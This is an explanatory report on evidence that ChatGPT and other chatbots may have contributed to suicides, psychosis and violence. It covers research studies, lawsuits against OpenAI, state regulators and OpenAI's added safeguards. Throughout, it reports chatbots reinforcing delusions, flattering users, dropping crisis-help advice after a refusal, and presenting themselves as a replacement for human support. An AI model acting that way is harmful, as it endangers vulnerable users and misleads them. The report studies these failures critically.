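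These logs are the best record of what happens in a delusional conversation, but they can't show how common such conversations are. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the study had no comparison group of people who used chatbots as heavily and stayed well. The clinical evidence is even weaker. Moore and colleagues cite a case study of one patient and a review of psychiatric notes. The review, by Olsen and colleagues, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have contributed to harm. Those notes record suspicions of harm and don't establish what would have happened to the patients otherwise.

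Simulations avoid the problem of self-selected users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models on 12-step delusional scenarios and concluded that all of them could reinforce a delusion. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play users with five kinds of psychological vulnerability in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another to rate how concerning the answers were. Answers were rated most concerning for simulated psychosis and mania, less so for depression, and less still for simulated users in good mental health. The researchers had told the simulated users to provoke failures, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. Clinicians who rated a sample agreed with the automated judge only moderately, though slightly more than they agreed with one another.

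Newer models did better than older ones in that study, except for Grok. Grok 4 had the worst score of the nine chatbots, and GPT-5 had the second best. In a separate test that used real chat histories, a later version of Grok was again the most likely to join in delusions and to facilitate harm. These results don't show that Grok has contributed to a death, but they undercut Musk's comparison of the two chatbots in his deposition.

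### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's safeguards can fail in long conversations. On 26 August 2025, the day Raine's parents sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which warns that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The company did not say how often this happened. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced an update meant to catch risk that builds up over time.

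*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of newer models, including Grok, 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and asked for the next reply. It then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation before the same messages. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages.

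In *DelusionEval*, the user's last message stayed the same and only the history grew. This design is stronger than a simulation in which the user becomes more extreme with every message, because worse answers there may simply reflect harder questions. One weakness is that another model, usually GPT-4o, had written the earlier replies, so the model under test had to continue a conversation that had already gone wrong and that it might never have reached by itself. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how much bad behaviour the history contained, and some effect of length remained. Every extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate at which models discouraged harm by about the same amount.

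Newer GPT models did much better than GPT-4o on the short histories. GPT-4o gave delusional replies to about 50% of the messages in that category, while GPT-5.4 did so for 15.6%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), in which human raters read the transcripts, has similar but more mixed findings. One rater wrote that GPT-4o showed "a complete absence of protective factors", while another saw GPT-5 redirect a user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence.

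A safeguard can also fail within two messages. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, the scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. All the chatbots recommended help at first, nearly always in their first reply. After a single refusal, eight of the 17 stopped recommending it in at least half of their conversations. Depending on the chatbot, the recommendations continued through an average of 0.01 to 9.94 refusals.

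Where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one always stopped recommending help sooner, and average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. The newer versions are not necessarily more dangerous. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, kept repeating its advice but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed, while some chatbots that stopped recommending help kept asking. Chatbots asked what was keeping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it, although suicide-prevention courses teach people to ask this. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

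Teenagers may also weaken a chatbot's safeguards by arguing with it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University, simulated 32,555 conversations between adolescents and 18 chatbots. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failure rates involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions for dealing with teenagers.

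Most of these tests used the programming interfaces for software developers, not the ChatGPT app. The failure rates could be lower in the app because it may add instructions and filters, or higher because it can remember earlier conversations.

### Memory

Many chatbots now keep notes on their users and use those notes in later conversations. If someone spends a week describing their life as hopeless, the notes may still include that description when they start a conversation about something else, and the chatbot may treat it as a settled fact about them.

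For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then tested how five models answered requests for personal advice with and without a profile drawn from each student's chats. The profile raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

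Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but broader effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier personal conversation also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different person, whereas a long stretch of impersonal analysis slightly lowered it. This suggests that the intimacy of a conversation increases a chatbot's agreement more than its length does.

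Both studies of memory measured agreement, mostly over everyday matters, and neither tested whether a suicidal theme carries over from one session to the next. OpenAI said of the April update that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory could also protect people by letting a chatbot take into account that a user talked about suicide in an earlier chat. OpenAI said it was working on ways to respond to such disclosures in later chats.

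### Taking the place of other people

Several families say that their relative hid nothing from ChatGPT, while parents, friends or therapists knew much less. In the best-known example, ChatGPT assured Raine that it was "still your friend." The audit by Nepal and colleagues suggests that some chatbots generally present themselves as the user's support. The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it did this (rank correlation −0.80, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When the scripted user declined a crisis line and asked to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 answered, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This might comfort a lonely person, but it might also remove a reason to call anyone.

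Romantic talk may keep users talking longer. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romantic talk may not be the cause, since people who are enjoying a conversation are more likely both to flirt and to stay.

Trials in ordinary users have not found that chatbots generally isolate people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days for three weeks, while the others played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others in the first two weeks, the opposite of what would be expected if chatbots replaced human contact.

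A four-week study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found that the people who used a chatbot most each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for where they started on each measure. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so something else, such as a bad month, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

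A chatbot can displace professional help only where that help is available. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that the median country has 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people, so many users would have no professional to turn to even without a chatbot.

### Dangerous information

A chatbot could also contribute to a death by telling someone how to do something dangerous. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, but admits that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked.

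The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an audit by McBain and colleagues, who asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 answers. Experts had ranked the questions by risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, and all three chatbots declined the most dangerous. Across the studies it covers, the review finds that chatbots handle the lowest-risk and highest-risk questions well but fail on those in between, where it matters most who is asking. A question about a medicine may be harmless from a nurse but alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

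Moore and colleagues ran a harder test using real histories of people in trouble. GPT-4o facilitated harm in 6.7% of its replies in that category, and GPT-5.4 family models did so in fewer than 1%. Companies have probably done more to suppress this mechanism than any other, at least where the request is explicit. Advice on drugs, the subject of the complaint over Sam Nelson's death, is harder to restrict because much of it is legitimate.

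Even when a chatbot clearly fails, the death might have happened anyway. Much dangerous information is also available in books and search results. A family that blames an answer from ChatGPT would have to argue that the user would not have found the information elsewhere, or that getting it from a trusted companion made the user more likely to act on it.

### Help, and who turns to chatbots

In one American survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 24% of adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Some of them may be alive because a chatbot calmed them or persuaded them to call someone. These people don't file lawsuits and seldom appear in the news, and a study that recruits people who were harmed will not include them. The public record is therefore bound to make chatbots look worse than they are, though nobody can say by how much.

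Trials offer some evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly with a generative AI therapy chatbot, compared with people on a waiting list. That is a weak comparison, because almost any attention may be better than none. According to *Lost in Delusion*, older therapy chatbots reduced symptoms in the short term but had only a limited advantage over other active treatments. Unlike ChatGPT, these chatbots were all built for therapy.

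GPT-4o was quite good at recognising a good reply to a suicidal person. On a standard test in which people rate possible replies, it scored about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, according to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than trained professionals, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. The test covers recognising a good reply to a short example, whereas the lawsuits allege that GPT-4o failed to give one after weeks of intimate conversation.

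People already in danger may also turn to chatbots more than others do. Someone awake at three in the morning, ashamed and unwilling to see a doctor, has good reasons to prefer a chatbot. Nepal and colleagues note that people with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. In that case, many people who died would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks even if it had no effect on them.

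Reported cases of AI psychosis include a disproportionate number of first episodes, according to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, so chatbots can't simply be attracting people who already had a diagnosis. But psychosis often develops for months before anyone diagnoses it, and a person in that early phase might well spend long nights explaining a new theory to a chatbot. To tell whether chatbots contribute to psychosis or attract people already developing it, researchers would have to follow vulnerable people from before they began using chatbots heavily. The trials on loneliness lasted three and four weeks and did not set out to measure suicide or psychosis.

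### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have demonstrated several of these mechanisms in models. Chatbots agree too much with users, and training on human approval can make this worse, as can a personal profile, which often does. Their safeguards weaken when the history is long or the user refuses, and some chatbots present themselves as a replacement for outside help. Chatbots have also given dangerous assistance in tests, although recent GPT models seldom did.

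Researchers have demonstrated much less in people. Experiments have shown that a sycophantic chatbot makes users more certain that they are right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. Heavy use is correlated with loneliness and dependence, but it could be either a cause or a result of them.

The evidence linking any of this to a death comes from individual cases. In the chat logs of Raine, Soelberg and Gordon, ChatGPT behaves much as the tests would predict, which makes it plausible that it contributed to their deaths. The logs can't show whether the three would have lived without it.

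## What have courts and regulators done about deaths linked to ChatGPT?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Judges have ruled mainly on procedure, such as whether related cases should go ahead together. The number of suits has kept growing, and many of the newer ones concern people who never used ChatGPT.

| Suits against OpenAI | Number | Position in early December 2026 |
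|---|---|---|
| Coordinated cases in San Francisco's state court, over deaths and other harm | 33 | One judge is managing them, and the main legal questions are open |
| Federal cases in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting | 37 | Families filed seven in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 in September |
| Federal case in San Francisco over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death | 1 | A judge refused to halt or dismiss it in April |
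| Federal cases in Florida, apparently all over the Florida State University shooting | At least 2 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss at least one |
| Suits by state attorneys general | 9 | Florida sued in June and eight other states in October |

### What the families must prove

Most of the families' suits combine several claims, and a family can win on one and lose on the others.

Relatives who claim defective design argue that ChatGPT was dangerous even when it worked as OpenAI intended. The petition that led to the San Francisco proceeding, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists the features the plaintiffs object to, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, replies that affirm the user's emotions, and round-the-clock availability that can take the place of other people.

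California juries can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a family shows that the design contributed to the harm, the company has to justify the design. It could naturally begin with the trade-off that Altman described in his reply to Musk.

Families may also have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes this as difficult because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a model produces one word rather than another. But OpenAI chose what to reward in training, what the chatbot remembers and when a conversation should stop. It also withdrew the sycophantic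 update of April 2025 within days, and its newer models reinforce delusions less often in tests. This suggests that a safer chatbot was possible, though not necessarily when GPT-4o came out.

To prove a failure to warn, the family must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and that a warning would have made a difference. The second point is hard to prove when the user was already in crisis, but it may be easier when a parent could have acted on the warning.

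Design and warning claims can succeed under strict liability, which can make the maker of a defective product liable even if it was careful. In a negligence claim, the family has to prove that OpenAI owed a duty to the person who was harmed and that it was careless, for example by testing too little.

The families of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The word "deliberately" is difficult to apply to a language model. The Shamblins also cite the law on manslaughter. If a defendant broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm, a court can presume negligence. These are civil claims, which can lead to damages but not to prison.

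A wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for their own loss. The estate can bring a separate claim, called a survival action, for harm the person could have sued over if they had lived. Both claims require proof of one of the underlying faults.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of most cases. Under California law, the fault must have been a substantial factor in the death, meaning a reasonable person would think it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause, but the claim normally fails if the person would have died anyway.

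The family has to persuade jurors only that its account is more likely than not. Jurors can decide that from one person's chat logs, without knowing how chatbots affect people in general, so a verdict against OpenAI would be weaker evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous overall than it might seem.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

OpenAI set out its defence in detail on 25 November 2025, in its answer to the suit by Raine's parents. OpenAI called his death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

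OpenAI pointed to Raine's condition before he began using the chatbot. He had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years and that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help. A jury that accepts this might conclude that he would have died whatever software he used. But a chatbot can make an existing illness worse, and American courts don't generally excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually fragile. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that it could not have expected such users, since Altman acknowledged them in his reply to Musk.

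This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. The Shamblins allege that GPT-4o caused their son's mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). If they can prove that, an illness that began after he started using GPT-4o would count against OpenAI.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This is evidence that the chatbot did more than encourage him. The figure would be more informative alongside the total number of messages and what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals, since its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

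The referrals could even help the family, because it might seem that a system that detected danger 100 times should have ended the conversation. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines argued in their complaint that OpenAI could identify and end dangerous conversations, and that it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

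OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Misuse is usually a strong defence only when the company could not have foreseen it, and a lonely teenager confiding in a friendly chatbot is easy to foresee. The argument would be weaker still against Suzanne Adams's estate, because she took no part in her son's conversations with ChatGPT.

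Outsiders can't yet judge whether the Raine family or OpenAI has described the chats more fairly. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. It added in December that the Raines wanted to keep only part of the transcripts secret, and that the court would decide.

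### Whether ChatGPT is a product and its replies are speech

OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the San Francisco proceeding as "a software-based service". Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, generally applies to products. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the families would probably lose their strict liability claims, though they could still sue for negligence. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides, notes that some people would call the rules for products "highly punitive".

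Courts have disagreed about whether similar software is a product. National Law Review describes two 2023 rulings in California. A state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service", while a federal judge declined to classify social-media platforms as a whole and asked whether each disputed feature was a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a much older California case, in which the court ruled that the state could not tax software supplied on punch cards, because the "true object" of the deal was a service. That precedent favours OpenAI, but it concerns sales tax and is a poor guide to liability for a death.

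The closest ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in a Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. She sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, and she treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations were about specific design features. The petition in San Francisco similarly describes ChatGPT as a collection of design choices.

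Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, as Daily Journal reported. The First Amendment limits courts' power to punish speech and protects people's right to receive it. If a chatbot's replies count as protected speech, OpenAI could use the First Amendment as a defense against any claim based on what ChatGPT wrote, including negligence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called her decision a "punt", which is fair, since she left the question open.

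Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to AI Productivity's *California Court Consolidates 12+ ChatGPT Harm and Suicide Lawsuits Against OpenAI*. The settlement doesn't bind OpenAI, and it makes an appeal court less likely to review Conway's reasoning, which judges in California are free to reject.

*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in its answer to the Raines. This law protects online services from most suits over content that other people post. The defence looks weak because ChatGPT's replies are not posts by someone else. Daily Journal went further and stated that Section 230 does not apply to AI companies in wrongful-death cases, though that is a prediction until a court rules on it.

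### The coordinated cases in California

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate 12 suits, at least seven of which concerned deaths, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The suits remain separate, but one judge handles the evidence and legal questions they share.

OpenAI supported the petition. Raine's father and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. The Raines had sued first, so they may have feared having to wait for everyone else. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a coordinating judge took over and barred challenges to the complaints in the meantime. This is one reason the main legal questions were still open months later.

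OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published that month, asked the public to "reserve judgment" because the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant circumstances. This advice is reasonable, and it also applies to OpenAI's own filings.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. At a hearing on 24 July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Schulman then appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would replace them if they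 could not cooperate.

The number had reached 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question still before the court. No trial date, verdict or OpenAI settlement appears to be public in any of the death cases.

### The federal ruling on Soelberg's death

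Soelberg's estate sued in federal court in December 2025, separately from his mother's estate. OpenAI asked the court to halt or dismiss the case because the state case covered the same events. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

His ruling was procedural but touched on causation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports his reasoning that a chatbot might encourage delusions and so lead to Adams's death without causing Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. What OpenAI knew could also differ between the two deaths, because the risk that a user will harm himself differs from the risk that he will harm someone else. Juries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two deaths on the same day without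 contradicting each other.

Soelberg's estate alleges that the murder-suicide would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Its complaint also describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", a phrase OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote to argue that he was already prone to delusions.

### Suits over users, filed since January 2026

Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI on 12 May over his fatal overdose, which had previously been known only from press reports. They call ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). In October, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy filed a similar suit, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death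 Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Both families have to show that the person followed ChatGPT's advice and that it led to the death, but they don't have to show why someone died by suicide.

The suicide cases also continued, with the suits over Faith Madison and the young Canadian woman. In July a Californian man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He survived, so he can testify about what the chatbot's replies meant to him.

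Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into bleak philosophical conversations, then romanticised death when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is weak evidence for the family's allegation, since a philosophy tutor would use the same words.

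Two other points could matter more in court. The family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that Mathias had no history of mental-health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not easily reuse the prior-risk argument it made against the Raines. Mathias also died eight months after the Raines sued and seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls, so the company could hardly say it was unaware of the danger to teenagers.

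Tech Justice Law announced two more suits alongside the Habibs', on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, and both are now recovering.

### Suits over mass shootings

The largest group of new suits concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, on 10 February 2026. Seven suits filed in April alleged that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). Plaintiffs including students, teachers and a principal filed 30 more on 2 September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026).

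The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 led to claims in a Florida federal court. One is *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, which National Law Review describes as brought on behalf of a victim. It is probably the suit by the widow of a man who was killed. Elizabeth Mall filed *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) on 14 July, apparently over the same shooting. The complaint opens by quoting Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, whose remark that if ChatGPT were a person it "would be facing charges for murder" is political rhetoric with no legal weight.

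In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge if OpenAI did flag the account there. The second raises the question, mostly absent from the suicide cases, of whether a chatbot company owes any duty to strangers its users might attack. One drawback of a duty to report is that the company would have to give the police some users' private conversations, and many of those users would never have hurt anyone.

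### State and federal regulators

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, to explain how they assess and limit their chatbots' effects on children. The orders sought information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, relying partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

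The states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The harms they allege include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say that ChatGPT makes users dependent through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion. As evidence that OpenAI's reassurances were misleading, they point to the app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, safeguards that users can easily get around, and a promise of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI did not keep. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

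A state that sues OpenAI for deception may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It has to show that the company's statements were misleading, and OpenAI's admissions about long conversations and emotional dependency could help it do so. These suits may succeed even when a family's lawsuit fails, but their outcomes would be weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT causes deaths.

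The eight October suits are also not fully independent, because the states coordinated them, share lawyers and use long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims with those that states made against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which Meta settled in August 2026. If OpenAI settles in the same way, the states could win money and changes to ChatGPT without any court deciding whether it had harmed anyone.

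## How well do ChatGPT's safeguards protect vulnerable users?

ChatGPT's safeguards improved considerably between August 2025 and September 2026, judging by OpenAI's tests and the few outside tests that compare its older and newer models. The safeguards still fail in a noticeable share of hard cases, and an update in August 2026 made ChatGPT worse in long simulated conversations about self-harm. All these tests score only what ChatGPT writes, so they can't show whether fewer users now come to harm.

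### The safeguards on the day of the exchange

The oldest safeguard is training: OpenAI teaches its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to suggest crisis lines. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. The update covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says more than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal replies to difficult messages and rating different models' replies.

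In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", offers exercises to calm panic and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. This is nearly the opposite of what it told Stein-Erik Soelberg about his mother. But companies choose such examples to show how they want a model to respond, so the example is little evidence of how often ChatGPT responds that way. GPT-5.2, released in December, scored higher again on OpenAI's internal tests for self-harm and emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

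OpenAI also runs software that looks for signs of acute distress. In September 2025, it began sending some of the conversations this software flagged to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models follow its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations away from less safe models still in use.

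Austin Gordon's death suggests that this system had gaps. His last long conversation took place in October 2025, after the routing had begun, yet Futurism found only one hotline referral in it. Either the routing did not yet cover his conversation, the software failed to detect the danger, or the model that took over failed to respond to it.

When a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team of human reviewers read the conversation and could report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. An adult who described a suicide plan to ChatGPT in January 2026 could therefore expect it to urge them to contact someone, but apparently it would not alert anyone itself.

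Teenagers had more protection. Since September 2025, parents had been able to link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT would not work, switch off its memory and be notified if the system detected acute distress. These controls help only if a parent knows about the account and sets them up, and a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts may well be hiding the conversations too.

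OpenAI announced a further safeguard for teenagers on 20 January 2026, the day of the exchange. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how their use changes over time. If the model's estimate is that the user may be a minor, or if the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT restricts content such as depictions of self-harm, violent or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and material that promotes extreme dieting. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

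Altman did not mention age prediction in his reply to Musk, although it was a concrete answer to Musk's warning about people's loved ones. It would have been only a partial answer, because only two of the ten ChatGPT users whose deaths were on the public record that day, Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey, were under 18.

### What OpenAI has added since

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact to adult users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the detection software later finds talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm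 came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no part of the conversation.

This partly addresses the complaint of Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, that ChatGPT had no way to alert anyone. But users must choose a contact in advance, and they can remove that person at any time. Someone who wants to hide a crisis from their family is unlikely to sign up. Although an hour is quick for a human review, the alert may come too late if the user is about to act.

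A week later OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes when a user shows signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later chats if a serious safety concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. For example, a question about medicines might look harmless by itself but alarming alongside a note that the same person had talked about dying the day before.

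OpenAI reported that its May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the danger was spread over several conversations. It did not give the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries must contain mistakes, which could lead ChatGPT to treat a healthy user as suicidal.

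OpenAI also gave later models extra training for teenagers. It says the models should not engage in romantic role play with a minor or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships, and should encourage a struggling teenager to talk to a parent, teacher or counsellor. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, about three months after age prediction launched. His family's lawsuit may reveal whether the system had identified him as a minor and, if it had, why the restrictions on self-harm content did not prevent the conversations his family describes.

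### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". OpenAI published only the percentage, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so it comes to about 1.2 million people.

The headline *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* loosely describes this estimate. A student writing an essay about suicide is discussing it but should not count, while someone in danger who only hints at their plans might not count either. For messages, OpenAI used a wider definition that included implicit as well as explicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and found such signs in 0.05% of all messages.

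The estimate for possible psychosis or mania was 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people. The estimate for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was 0.15%, or 1.2 million people. Adding the three groups would overstate the total, because some people belong to more than one.

All these figures depend on software that sorts conversations according to OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the results substantially because such conversations are so rare. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would add about 800,000 people to the weekly count. It could also miss many people who conceal their intentions or express them indirectly. OpenAI did not publish the software's error rate with the estimate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 1.2 million is too high or too low.

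Altman had made a rougher calculation a month earlier, in an interview with Tucker Carlson reported by Fortune (2025). He said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and that, if 10% of them use ChatGPT, perhaps 1,500 had talked to it and died anyway. This estimate applies the general suicide rate to ChatGPT's users, so it assumes that ChatGPT doesn't affect the risk, which the families dispute. Some of those users may also never have told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts.

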